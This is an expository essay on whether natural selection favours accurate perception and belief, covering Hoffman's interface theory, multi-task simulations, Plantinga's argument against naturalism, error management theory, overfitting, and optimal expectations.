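The count treats every payoff function as equally likely, which is hard to accept. Almost all of the ten billion functions are jagged, so 4 units of food might be worth a great deal, 5 nothing and 6 a great deal again. Berke and colleagues point out that an animal would gain nothing by perceiving a quantity whose payoffs jumped about at random, so selection would not favour the sense. This applies to most of the functions the proof counts. Smooth payoffs with a peak in the middle, like the frog's, are a better argument for Hoffman's view because real animals face them.

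In 2021 Prakash, Hoffman and three colleagues published the "fitness beats truth" theorem, which compares two ways of acting on uncertain evidence. In both, the animal first works out how probable each state of the world is, given what it senses. Under the "truth" strategy, it then acts as if the most probable state were real. Under the "fitness-only" strategy, it averages the payoffs over all possible states.

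Suppose an animal chooses between two ponds. Pond A has a 60% chance of being in a state worth 6 and a 40% chance of being in one worth nothing. Pond B has a 60% chance of being in a state worth 5 and a 40% chance of being in one worth 10. The truth strategy compares the values of the most likely states, 6 and 5, and chooses A, which is worth 3.6 on average. The fitness-only strategy chooses B, which is worth 7 on average. According to the theorem, if an animal has X different percepts, the probability that the fitness-only strategy drives the truth strategy to extinction is at least (X − 3)/(X − 1), taken over all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities. This lower bound is 0.78 for 10 percepts and 0.98 for 100.

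The theorem's name is misleading. The fitness-only strategy uses an accurate probability for every state, as an expected-utility maximiser does. The truth strategy loses because it throws away everything except its best guess. The theorem is therefore a good argument against acting on a best guess, but it doesn't show that inaccurate credences are an advantage. Hoffman can still reply that the animal needn't hold any credences about ponds. If natural selection has already built the averaged payoffs into its perception, the animal could simply see B as better than A. This works only while the payoffs stay the same, and the main objection to his theory starts from that limitation.

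### Animals with more than one goal

Berke and colleagues suppose that the frog lays eggs and also eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. A frog that sees very fresh and very salty pools as the same colour cannot tell which pools have the most nutritious larvae.

The table extends their example. Larvae are worth 20 in the freshest pool and 2 less at each step up in saltiness. On a third task, hiding from a predator that avoids salt, the payoff rises with saltiness. Each entry is the average payoff of the frog's better colour for that task.

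| Task | Frog that sees middling or extreme | Frog that sees low or high |
|---|---|---|
| Laying eggs | 17.6 | 11 |
| Finding larvae | 10 | 16 |
| Hiding from the predator | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 37.6 | 42 |

The frog that sees only whether a pool is middling or extreme gains nothing from its eyes on the last two tasks, because its red and green pools both average 10. It still scores slightly higher than the veridical frog over the first two tasks, 27.6 to 27, but adding the third makes the veridical frog fitter.

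Berke and colleagues simulated this kind of competition with 11 amounts of a resource and two percepts, red and green. Each of 1,000 agents started with a randomly assigned colour for each amount. About 99% of the 2,048 possible colourings are not veridical, so veridical perception began at a disadvantage. In every generation, each agent made 100 choices between resources. Before each choice, it learned which payoff function applied, worked out whether red or green resources had the higher average payoff, and took one of that colour. Agents then reproduced in proportion to their total payoffs, and each of an offspring's 11 colours had a 0.1% chance of switching.

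The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times for each number of tasks, with 1,500 generations in every run. With one task, the most common strategy at the end was veridical in 8% of runs. In most of these, the payoff happened to peak near one end of the scale, so separating good from bad also separated more from less. The share of runs rose to 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

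Few animals face 2,000 separate tasks, but two very different uses for the same sense can be enough to favour accurate perception. In another set of runs, Berke and colleagues used only two tasks and varied how much their payoff functions overlapped. Veridical strategies came out on top in about 10% of runs when the functions were almost identical, in 91% when they overlapped by about half, and in all runs when they overlapped by about a tenth.

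"Veridical" in these simulations means only that all the red amounts lie on one side of all the green ones. In the runs with 2,000 tasks, 82% of the final agents divided the scale into blocks of five and six, so they could only tell low from high. The simulation also assumes a real quantity that runs from 1 to 11, and it can show that selection preserves the order of such a quantity. Hoffman also doubts that space, time and saltiness exist outside our perception, and the simulation can't show that they do.

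### Which distinctions selection keeps

Berke and colleagues ran simulations but gave no proof. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* provides one for an animal that perceives the world in the same way whatever it is doing. Dalla Riva compares any two states of the world, such as two levels of saltiness, by squaring the difference between their payoffs on each of the animal's tasks and averaging the results, with more weight on frequent or important tasks. The average is zero when the two states have the same payoff on practically every task, and above zero otherwise.

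An animal that can't tell apart two states that its tasks treat differently has to act on an average of their payoffs, which is wrong for at least one of them. Dalla Riva measures this loss by squared error, the same measure used earlier for a person's average loss from acting on a mistaken credence. He proves that the loss is zero if and only if the animal never has the same percept for two such states. To avoid any loss, it therefore needs at least one percept for each group of states that its tasks treat alike.

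For a frog that only lays eggs, levels 1 and 11 are equivalent, as are 2 and 10, and so on, so six percepts are enough. Once the frog also hunts larvae, no two levels are equivalent and it needs 11. A frog with fewer percepts has to confuse some levels, but some confusions increase its error far more than others. If it faces all three tasks in the table equally often and every level is equally common, confusing level 1 with level 11 adds 12.1 to its average squared error, while confusing 5 with 7 adds about 0.5. Once one task makes two levels differ, adding more tasks can't make them equivalent again, so the number of distinctions worth keeping never falls as tasks are added.

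Selection preserves only the distinctions that an animal's tasks require. If no task depends on telling two states apart, the animal is equally fit whether or not it can, so selection neither preserves nor removes the distinction. A bat and a monkey in the same forest can each perceive accurately everything that matters to them and still perceive very different things. Dalla Riva calls this kind of accuracy ecological veridicality.

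His result also explains why the interface won when there was a single task. With enough percepts, an interface agent and a fully veridical agent both have zero loss on that task, so the interface agent does better only if percepts are scarce or require a lot of resources.

Dalla Riva's simulations suggest that the variety of the tasks matters more than their number. He evolved populations of 500 agents with 11 states and 11 available percepts, using six families of tasks. When the tasks separated every pair of states widely, about 63% of agents ended up with a different percept for each state. In a family whose closest pair of states was about a fifth as far apart, about 17% did, and in the other four families almost none did. Within each family, giving the agents more tasks per generation had almost no effect. Mutation keeps producing agents that confuse similar states, and when this barely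 reduces their fitness, selection is too weak to remove them.

### Whether perception stays the same when goals change

All of this assumes that a frog sees the same colours whether it is looking for larvae or for somewhere to lay eggs. If its vision changed with its goal, it could have a separate interface for each task. Hoffman's argument would then apply to each interface, and adding more tasks would not make the frog's perception accurate.

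Berke and colleagues think human vision doesn't change in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. Knowledge doesn't change what the person sees, and Berke and colleagues argue that goals don't either, except by directing attention. Other psychologists have reported many effects of goals and circumstances on perception. One well-known study found that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks. But the effect disappeared when later experimenters gave their volunteers a different explanation for the backpack, which suggests that the volunteers had been responding to what they thought the study was about.

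Whether perception adapts to the task at hand is still controversial, and Berke and colleagues make their argument conditional on the answer. Partial adaptation would weaken their conclusion without reversing it. Dalla Riva suggests that an animal whose perception adapts somewhat to each task is like one with fewer tasks, so selection would preserve fewer distinctions in what it perceives.

An animal with more senses than tasks could also escape the pressure towards accurate perception, because one sense could specialise in eggs and another in larvae. Berke and colleagues accept this, and also that an animal with very few goals, perhaps a dung beetle, may perceive the world much as Hoffman describes. Humans, by contrast, have very many goals. We can see a branch as firewood, a walking stick, a weapon or a splint, and we can think of uses for it that none of our ancestors had.

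Even for a single need, an animal may have to sense more than "good" or "bad". Dalla Riva describes an argument by the psychologist Barton Anderson, who replied to Hoffman in 2015. An animal has to keep many quantities within a narrow range, and to correct one it must know whether it is too high or too low. Sensing only that its blood glucose was bad would give it little help in deciding whether to eat. The payoff peaks in the middle, as it does for the frog's eggs, but the two extremes require opposite responses. Hoffman's examples leave this out because his agents only choose between resources and never have to keep a quantity within a range.

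### What competent choices reveal

A theorem about agents, natural or artificial, supports a similar conclusion. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and each possible next state follows with some fixed probability P. The paper defines a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities.

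The agent receives goals. A goal may be to bring about a particular state, or to complete up to n sub-goals in order, or to complete any one of several such sequences. For every goal with at most n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0 always does as well as possible, and one with δ = 0.5 may succeed only half as often. Richens and colleagues prove that someone who can see the agent's choices, and nothing about how it works, can estimate every probability in the environment with an error no greater than:

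√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door, and an agent is asked to press it 50 times. The agent must first choose whether to aim for the door opening at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent will choose whichever is more likely. If the lever works half the time, the agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and switch to "at most k" when k is about 25. We can infer the probability that the lever works from the switching point, much as we can infer a person's credence from the highest price they will pay for a ticket.

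For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0, the largest possible error is √(0.5/50) = 0.1 when n = 51 and 0.05 when n = 201. An agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one (δ = 0.5) can still reveal a good model if it can handle long enough sequences. With n = 101, its largest possible error is again 0.1. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the probability is 0.01 and δ = 0, n = 51 allows an error of about 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent can do very well at most things without knowing how often rare things happen.

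Real agents don't succeed evenly at everything, so Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents that broke their assumption. They trained the agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to manage longer goals.

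The conclusion doesn't hold for agents with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its choices reveal nothing about the size of any single probability. If it prefers one action to another for opening the door, the first must be at least as likely to work, but the chances could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01. The agent is similar to Hoffman's single-task animal, which only needs to rank its options.

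Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions. The result covers agents that choose at random only if δ is below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin between two targets is at least half as good as the best one, yet its choices reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. When P is 0.5, the error limit for a perfect agent that can manage sequences of 101 steps is about 0.11 if it may randomise, compared with 0.07 if it never does.

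An agent needs a good model even of a world it can't properly see, because its goals concern the state of that world and not only what it observes. In the proof, the agent can wander at random and still complete every sub-goal in time, but it must first bet on which target is more likely, and for that it needs the right probability. It may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals concern only what the agent observes. For example, if every state looks the same and the agent only has to bring about a certain appearance, it needs no model.

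An animal's fitness depends on whether it has eaten, not on whether it seems to have eaten, so its situation is closer to the one in the theorem. But the theorem applies only to agents that already succeed at long and varied goals, and it doesn't show that natural selection produces them. Richens and colleagues also warn that the model is in the agent's pattern of choices, and they don't claim that the agent consults it or knows anything in a deeper sense.

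### Plantinga's argument

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga uses evolution to raise a wider doubt, about beliefs of every kind. He set out the argument in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) and later refined it. His target is the combination of evolution with naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. He has no quarrel with evolution by itself, since God could have guided it to give us reliable minds. The argument runs as follows:

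1. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our minds are reliable is low, or we can't tell what it is.
2. Anyone who accepts both and sees this has a reason to stop believing that their own mind is reliable.
3. Anyone who has such a reason also has a reason to doubt every belief that their mind produces.
4. Their belief in naturalism and evolution is one of those beliefs.

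Plantinga concludes that nobody who sees all this can rationally accept naturalism and evolution together.

Plantinga defends the first premise by considering how beliefs might affect behaviour. If they don't affect it at all, or affect it only through their physical properties in the brain and not through what they are about, selection would have no tendency to make them true. Even if the content of a belief does affect behaviour, many combinations of beliefs and desires lead to the same action. Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who meets a tiger. Paul wants to pet it, but he believes the best way to pet a tiger is to run away from it. He survives as well as someone who runs because he believes tigers are dangerous.

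The argument from many goals makes Paul's case less convincing. His mistake about petting protects him only when he meets a tiger and wants to pet it. He also has to decide whether to warn his children and where to sleep, and for each decision he would need another false belief or odd desire that happened to cancel out the mistake. True beliefs about tigers would work for all of these decisions.

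Plantinga describes a case that is harder to answer, in which a tribe believes that everything is a witch. Its members think tigers are dangerous witches and trees are tall witches. These beliefs are false, but they still distinguish tigers from trees. Dalla Riva's theorem gives no reason to expect selection to correct this mistake, because no task depends on whether trees are witches. Selection for useful distinctions gives us more reason to trust our judgements about which things are dangerous, near or edible than to trust our views about what things ultimately are.

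In *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism* (1998), Branden Fitelson and Elliott Sober object to Plantinga's defence of his first premise because it relies on what might have evolved. Selection acts only on the variants that exist in a population. Even if a strange set of false beliefs would have been just as useful as true ones, it was not necessarily just as likely to evolve. Its likelihood depends on which kinds of mind our ancestors had to start with.

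They also object that the second premise doesn't follow from the first. A claim can be improbable given one fact but very probable given everything a person knows. Only about one person in ten is left-handed, but a patient who has watched his dentist write with her left hand has no reason to doubt that she is left-handed. Similarly, someone who accepts naturalism and evolution also has a lifetime of evidence about when people's judgements are right. Plantinga replies that this evidence comes from the same minds whose reliability is in question, so relying on it is circular.

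Fitelson and Sober think the third premise has a gap too. Suppose Plantinga has shown that we shouldn't believe that at least 90% of our beliefs are true. It doesn't follow that we should doubt that half of them are true, or even a substantial minority. Plantinga needs that stronger conclusion to cast doubt on every belief, including belief in evolution. Treating the mind as simply reliable or unreliable also ignores that people are good at some subjects and bad at others, as psychologists have shown in many experiments.

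The charge of circularity remains, and Fitelson and Sober accept that nobody can answer someone who doubts all observations and all rules of reasoning at once. But they don't think this is a special problem for naturalists. A believer who trusts his mind because God designed it has to use that same mind to conclude that God exists and wouldn't deceive him.

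## When some mistakes are cheap and detail is expensive

Plantinga's Paul runs from a real tiger because of a false belief. Far more often, animals run when there is no predator. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse and several evolutionary psychologists argue that natural selection favours this, because running unnecessarily does little harm, while failing to run from a real predator can be fatal.

### Why most alarms should be false

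Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass. If it flees, it always escapes but loses 1 unit in energy and feeding time. If it stays, it loses nothing when no predator is there and 100 units when one is. If the chance of a predator is p, the average loss from staying is 100p, so the animal should flee whenever p is above its decision threshold of 0.01.

If the chance of danger is 0.05, about 95 of every 100 rustles come from something harmless. Over 100 rustles, an animal that always flees reacts wrongly about 95 times and loses 100 units in total, while one that always stays reacts wrongly only about 5 times but loses 500.

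*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies this reasoning to anxiety, pain, vomiting and coughing. People put up with a smoke alarm that goes off when they burn toast because one that stayed silent in a fire would be far worse. Better information reduces the number of false alarms without making anyone less safe. If the animal could recognise 80 of the 95 harmless rustles as harmless and never missed a predator, it would flee 20 times instead of 100.

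But getting better information can take too long. *The "Clinician's illusion" and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* describes Nesse's example of an impala that hears a noise too loud to be a mouse but not loud enough to be clearly a lion. Panic gets the impala moving before it knows what made the noise. Too little anxiety is dangerous for people too. According to *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, people who are not prone to anxiety survive less well in the long run than people who are moderately prone to it, partly because they have more accidents in early adulthood.

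The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss applied the same logic to human judgement in 2000 and called it error management theory. In *Biases in social judgment* (2003), Haselton and Buss argue that some of the biases psychologists have found are not flaws at all. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, give the general rule. A person should act as if a claim is true when the evidence is at least this many times as probable if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false:

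(prior chance that the claim is false × cost of a false alarm) / (prior chance that it is true × cost of a miss)

In their example, sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and jumping away from a stick counts as a loss of 1. If missing a snake were also a loss of 1, the ratio would be 9, and a walker should ignore anything that didn't look very much like a snake. If missing a snake is a loss of 50, the ratio is 0.18, and the walker should jump even at a shape that a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce. Because snakes are also rarer, the chance that such a shape is a snake is only about 2%.

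The same rule can call for scepticism. Haselton and Nettle imagine a woman judging whether a man would stay and help to raise a child. Suppose 40% of men would leave, missing a committed partner would harm her by 5 units, and being left alone with a child would harm her by 30. The ratio is now 4, so she should act as if he is committed only if she is at least 86% sure. Haselton and Buss therefore predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment. They also predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest, because a missed opportunity used to be the worse mistake for men.

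### A cautious policy needs no false belief

The predator calculation doesn't require the animal to think that a predator is probably there. The animal can have a credence of exactly 0.05 and still flee. McKay and Dennett make this objection to error management theory. An animal that refuses a doubtful food may be following a cautious policy, like the pedestrian who looks before crossing. Such an animal meets both the epistemic and the instrumental standard, because its credence fits the evidence and its action is the best one available.

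Haselton and Nettle's definitions don't distinguish biased behaviour from biased belief. They define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true", so an animal that flees has adopted the belief that there is a predator, whatever its credence. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, call behaviour biased if one kind of mistake outnumbers another, and beliefs biased if they depart systematically from what the evidence supports.

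They illustrate this with the film star George Clooney deciding whether to approach women in a bar. Suppose a missed opportunity matters so much more to him than a rejection that he will approach a woman even if his chance of success is only 1%. If he knows that 2% of women would welcome him, he will approach all of them, and 98% will turn him down. His behaviour looks very overconfident, but he has no false beliefs about his chances.

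One mistake doesn't have to be much worse than the other to have this effect. If one is z times as bad as the other, the threshold is 1/(1 + z). The threshold is 0.5 when the mistakes are equally bad, and 0.25 when one is three times as bad as the other. Raising the ratio from 20 to 100 only lowers the threshold from about 0.05 to 0.01.

Behaviour also doesn't reveal which belief lies behind it. If a man starts approaching more women, he may have come to think that they are more receptive, that missed opportunities matter more than he used to think, or that rejection isn't embarrassing in this particular bar. McKay and Efferson show that any of these changes, or countless combinations of them, could produce the same behaviour.

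### Evidence from human judgement

To show that people have biased beliefs of this kind, an experiment has to separate what they think from what they do. The psychologist John Neuhoff came close to doing this with loudspeakers moving on cables. Haselton and Nettle report that listeners judged sounds growing louder to be nearer than sounds growing quieter at the same distance. Because the distances were equal, at least one judgement had to be wrong, so the bias is in perception, not only in how quickly people get out of the way.

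Neuhoff's explanation is that it is better to be ready too early for an approaching object than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it is better still to judge the arrival time correctly and get ready early. Someone who knows that a ball will arrive in three seconds can duck after two, just as safely as someone who thinks it will arrive in two seconds, and will do better at catching it.

The evidence about sexual interest is harder to interpret. In 1982 the psychologist Antonia Abbey had men and women who didn't know each other talk briefly in pairs while a hidden man and a hidden woman watched. The male observers saw more sexual intent in the women than the female observers did. Since they watched the same conversations, it seems that the men and the women couldn't both have been right. But the experiment doesn't show who was wrong, and the female observers may have seen too little intent.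 McKay and Efferson add that men and women may bring different experience to such a conversation, so that each group's judgement fits its evidence, though they think Haselton and Buss have good evidence against a similar explanation.

In 2009, Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett studied a different bias, the tendency to expect streaks. Their participants searched for things such as fruit on a computer and, after each attempt, predicted whether the next would be a hit. The sequences were as random as coin tosses, but people expected streaks throughout the experiment. Wilke and Barrett suggested that this habit suits foragers, because food often grows in clumps.

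The experimenters paid the same amount for every correct prediction, so unequal costs can't explain the result. McKay and Efferson still doubt that it proves people held a false belief. Every way of guessing a coin toss is right half the time, so someone who knew that the sequence was random lost nothing by betting on streaks. McKay and Efferson propose telling people in advance that there will be exactly 50 hits and 50 misses in random order. If the first two attempts are hits, 48 of the remaining 98 will be hits, so a miss is slightly more likely. Anyone who kept betting on streaks would earn less on average.

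Some apparent biases have nothing to do with one kind of mistake being worse than another. In *Adaptive Rationality*, Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009) sort apparent biases into three categories, one of which is heuristics, or mental shortcuts.

Religion is another proposed case. Dominic Johnson and Jesse Bering argue that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing evolved because getting caught cheating used to do people more harm than missing a chance to cheat unnoticed. In one experiment, Bering and two colleagues casually told students that someone had recently noticed a dead graduate student's ghost in the testing room. These students were less willing to cheat on a computer task than students who hadn't heard the story. McKay and Dennett point out that the experimenters didn't record whether the students believed in ghosts. A person can tremble on a glass floor above the Grand Canyon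 without believing that she is in danger, and the students may likewise have felt watched without believing in the ghost.

### McKay and Dennett's three kinds of misbelief

Even if some of these biases involve false beliefs, natural selection may not have favoured the beliefs themselves. McKay and Dennett distinguish three ways misbeliefs arise.

| Kind of misbelief | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
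| Breakdown | The system that forms beliefs stops working properly | A patient with dementia thinks that his reflection is a stranger who follows him around |
| Tolerable by-product | The system works normally but has limits | A sensible person believes a skilful liar |
| Design feature | The system works normally, and the misbelief itself helped our ancestors | Disputed |

Whether a system is working normally depends on what it evolved to do. An immune system that attacks a transplanted heart may kill the patient, but it is working normally, because it evolved to attack foreign tissue. McKay and Dennett admit that the line between a breakdown and a tolerable limit on what a system can do is blurred, for example when someone makes mistakes because he is tired.

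A misbelief must meet four conditions to count as a design feature:

1. It helped people systematically in the evolutionary past. Harry's mistake about his flight was only lucky.
2. It helped the person who held it, and not, for example, the liar who caused it.
3. A cautious policy combined with accurate beliefs doesn't explain the behaviour equally well.
4. The misbelief itself was useful, and not just the system that produced it.

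The last condition excludes more than it may seem to. A smoke detector that goes off too often is better than one that misses fires, but one that caught every fire and never gave a false alarm would be better than either. The false alarms are worth tolerating for the sake of a sensitive detector, but nobody benefits from them. Similarly, a mind that is quick to see snakes may be better than one that is slow to see them, but each false sighting still does some harm.

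Useful errors may also be hard to sustain. People who put on lenses that turn everything upside down are disoriented at first, but they adjust within a few days. If one part of the mind always exaggerated danger by the same amount, the rest might similarly learn to correct for it. McKay and Dennett think that an exaggeration can last only where nothing checks it against reality. They conclude that, of the candidates they consider, only positive illusions meet all the conditions.

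Cokely and Feltz, in *Adaptive diversity and misbelief*, reply that such misbeliefs are probably much more common. McKay and Dennett count any belief that is even slightly wrong as a misbelief, and many slightly wrong beliefs do their holders some good. Neurotic people tend to think the world is dangerous and other people tend not to, so at least one group is mistaken, and both views may benefit the people who hold them. This is a fair complaint about how loosely McKay and Dennett define "misbelief" and "benefit". But Cokely and Feltz's list of conditions omits the third one above, which most cases of error management fail.

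### Minds that can't hold fine probabilities

A cautious policy works only if the animal has a reasonably accurate credence and can weigh it against how bad each kind of mistake would be. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, doubt that brains can usually do this, because keeping track of how likely and how bad each mistake is would take effort and the calculation could go wrong. A biased belief might use less energy and allow a faster response. It might also have been easier to evolve from abilities our ancestors already had. Selection can't take a population through a stage in which it is worse off, so it might have settled on a biased belief even if a cautious policy would have been better.

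Johnson and colleagues offer these as possible explanations but don't show that any of them applies to a particular bias. McKay and Efferson agree that a biased belief can be best for an animal that can't form accurate ones, and they argue that error management theory has to assume such a limit. They also see a difficulty for evolutionary psychologists, who tend to think the mind consists of many specialised parts. If the parts are independent, selection should be able to make each one accurate without harming the others.

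Suppose an animal can register only three credences that a predator is nearby: 0, 0.5 and 1. The real chance is 0.05. An animal that rounds down to 0 stays where it is and loses 5 on average, while one that rounds up to 0.5 flees and loses 1. Rounding up is epistemically worse, because the evidence doesn't support a credence of 0.5 and 0 is much closer to the real chance. But it makes the animal more likely to survive.

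The state labelled 0.5 could be read as meaning only "possibly dangerous", which would make it accurate. Whether that reading is right depends on what else the animal uses the state for. The philosopher Christopher Stephens argued in 2001 that when beliefs and desires are separate and combine to guide action, natural selection favours reliable ways of forming beliefs in a broad range of circumstances, though not all. The case for "better safe than sorry" is strongest when a belief guides only one decision.

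Suppose the animal uses the same credence to decide whether to move its young. Moving them brings a loss of 20, and leaving them brings a further loss of 100 if a predator is there, so the animal should move them when its credence is above 0.2. The table gives the average loss for each credence when the real chance of a predator is 0.05.

| Credence | Fleeing decision | Decision about the young | Total cost |
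|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays: 5 | Leaves them: 5 | 10 |
| 0.05 | Flees: 1 | Leaves them: 5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | Flees: 1 | Moves them: 20 | 21 |

The exaggerated credence was better than a credence of 0 when the animal only had to decide whether to flee, but it is now the worst of the three. Natural selection could still favour it if the animal rarely had to decide about its young. As with perception, the more uses a belief has, the less room there is for a helpful distortion.

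#### A frog that takes risks

An animal can also avoid error by making fewer distinctions, but this has a drawback too. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, compare two frogs that snap at flies and sometimes swallow airgun pellets. One frog notices only whether something is a fly or a pellet, without telling which, and always snaps at it. The other tries to tell flies from pellets and sometimes gets it wrong.

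Suppose a fly goes past a quarter of the time, a pellet half the time and nothing the rest of the time. A fly is worth 2 and a pellet is worth −3. The first frog never has a false belief, but it loses 1 on average. If the second frog confuses flies and pellets one time in five, 15% of its beliefs are false, and it gains 0.1 on average.

Roche and Sober also give a case in which pellets are five times as common as flies, eating a pellet carries a penalty of 80, and a frog that is wrong more than half the time does better than one that is never wrong. This gives little reason to favor error, because a frog that never ate anything would do better than both.

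The second frog violates neither standard if its senses support what it believes, because evidence can support a belief that might be false. A frog that refuses to distinguish flies from pellets avoids mistakes only by forming no belief about the difference that matters most to it.

### Simple models that predict better than truer ones

Scientists with limited data face a similar choice about how much detail to include. Sober imagines comparing the average heights of corn plants in two fields. Nobody should believe that the averages are exactly equal. But if the samples are small and their averages are close, assuming that the fields have the same average may lead to better predictions.

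Suppose the standard deviation of heights in each field is 4 inches, and the real averages differ by 1 inch. A researcher measures ten plants from each field in order to predict the averages of later samples. She can predict each field from its own sample, or she can assume that the fields are the same and predict both from the combined average. If σ is the standard deviation, n the number of plants measured in each field and d the real difference, the expected squared errors, added up over the two fields, are:

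- separate averages: 2σ²/n
- one combined average: σ²/n + d²/2

These leave out chance variation in the later samples, which no model can predict. The combined average is less affected by chance because it uses twice as many plants, but it is wrong about each field by half the real difference, d. Here the errors are 3.2 for separate averages and 2.1 for the combined one, so the false assumption gives better predictions. This happens whenever d is less than about 1.41σ/√n, or 1.8 inches in this case. Sober reports a solution by Branden Fitelson with a similar limit, 1.35σ/√n.

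With 1,000 plants from each field, the errors would be 0.03 for separate averages and 0.52 for the combined one, so the truer model would predict much better. The real averages would predict best of all, but the researcher doesn't know them, so she is in the same position as the passenger looking for Fred's house.

Separate averages do badly here because of overfitting, which happens when a model matches accidents in the data that won't happen again. The more adjustable numbers a model has, the more accidents it can match. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved a theorem that provides a way to correct for this, and Sober and the philosopher Malcolm Forster used it in 1994 to explain why simpler models often predict better. The researcher chooses the values of a model's k adjustable numbers that make the data most probable, and then calculates:

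score = ln(probability of the data) − k

Under certain assumptions, this is an unbiased estimate of how well the model will predict new data. A higher score is better.

Roche and Sober apply the formula to 15 measurements of July rainfall and the height of corn in August. A curve with 15 adjustable numbers can go through every point, so it gives the data a probability of 1 and scores 0 − 15 = −15. A straight line has three adjustable numbers: its slope, its starting height and the amount of scatter around it. If the best line gives the data a probability of 2/3, it scores −0.4 − 3 = −3.4. The line scores higher than the curve if it gives the data a probability above about six in a million.

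Fifteen measurements are too few for this method. Roche and Sober cite a recommendation of at least 40 measurements for every adjustable number, which would mean 120 for the line. Statisticians disagree about how large the penalty for complexity should be, but according to Sober they agree that a false model can sometimes predict better than a true one.

The score doesn't measure how likely a model is to be true. If the complicated curve also allows for scatter, every straight line is a special case of it, so the curve can't be less probable than the line, even though the line may have the better score. Using the line for predictions violates neither epistemic nor instrumental rationality, provided that the researcher doesn't believe the relationship is exactly straight.

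Someone who has well-founded credences and reasons carefully can avoid overfitting without using a model she knows to be false. Suppose the samples from the two cornfields average 60 and 62 inches, and long experience has shown that real differences between such fields have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 inch. Most of the gap is then probably due to chance. Her best estimate of the real difference is about 0.4 inches, so she should predict 60.8 inches for one field and 61.2 for the other. Over many such pairs of fields, her method would have an average error of about 2.0, compared with 2.1 for the combined average and 3.2 for separate averages. But her method requires long experience and more calculation, and the improvement is so small that it may be sensible to use the combined average anyway.

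## Beliefs that change feelings, effort or the facts themselves

The researcher with two cornfields can use one average for both without believing it is accurate for each, but someone who acts as if she will be promoted without believing it misses the pleasure of looking forward to the promotion.

### The pleasure of expecting good things

People enjoy a holiday for weeks before it starts. Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005) counts this enjoyment as part of a person's welfare. Economists who argue that accurate beliefs are best for people usually leave it out.

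In the simplest version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model, a person makes a choice now and gets the result later. For now she feels as good as she expects the result to be, and later she feels as good as it turns out to be. Her welfare is the average of the two. She chooses whatever is best according to her beliefs, which may differ from the true chances, and Brunnermeier and Parker look for the beliefs that give her the highest welfare. They assume she can believe only in things that are possible, so she can't expect to win a lottery without a ticket. They also assume she doesn't know that her beliefs are biased, because otherwise she could work out the true chances.

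The ticket example shows why some optimism pays. When the price is unknown, a buyer with credence q loses (q − p)²/2 on average if the true chance is p. Suppose that each unit of extra credence also gives her pleasure worth a. Her net gain from optimism is then:

a(q − p) − (q − p)²/2

The table shows the result when a is 0.05 and the true chance is 0.8.

| Credence | Pleasure | Average loss on tickets | Net gain |
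|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.00045 |
| 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.0075 | 0.01125 | −0.00375 |

The pleasure grows in proportion to the exaggeration, q − p, and the loss grows with its square, so the pleasure is larger when the exaggeration is small enough, however small a is. The net gain is highest when q − p equals a and disappears when q − p reaches 2a. Even the highest net gain is tiny here compared with the 0.32 that a buyer with the right credence earns on average from the tickets.

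If mistakes did ten times as much harm while the pleasure stayed the same, the best exaggeration would shrink from 0.05 to 0.005. Brunnermeier and Parker expect this pattern in real life, noting that people tend to be more realistic when they have more to lose, and that weather forecasters and oddsmakers make very accurate predictions.

In this model, optimism never improves anyone's choices. A person with accurate beliefs already chooses what is best for her welfare, so any change in what she does makes her worse off. The only benefit of optimism is the pleasure of anticipation. The model therefore gives her a reason to be slightly too hopeful about next summer's weather, but not to let that hope change what she does.

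Brunnermeier and Parker also apply their model to investors. Suppose a share pays 1.2 with a probability of 0.75 and 0.4 with a probability of 0.25. It pays 1 on average, so if it costs 1, investors who dislike risk and have accurate beliefs will neither buy it nor bet against it. If investors have optimal expectations instead, the price settles at 0.986. At that price, 78% of them believe that the chance of the good result is 0.82 and buy the share, while the other 22% believe that the chance is only 0.38 and bet against it, so nobody has the correct credence of 0.75. The second group is pessimistic about the share but hopeful about its own bet, and that hope gives it pleasure. The same reasoning explains why people buy lottery tickets that lose money on average, since a very large prize is pleasant to dream about and the ticket is cheap.

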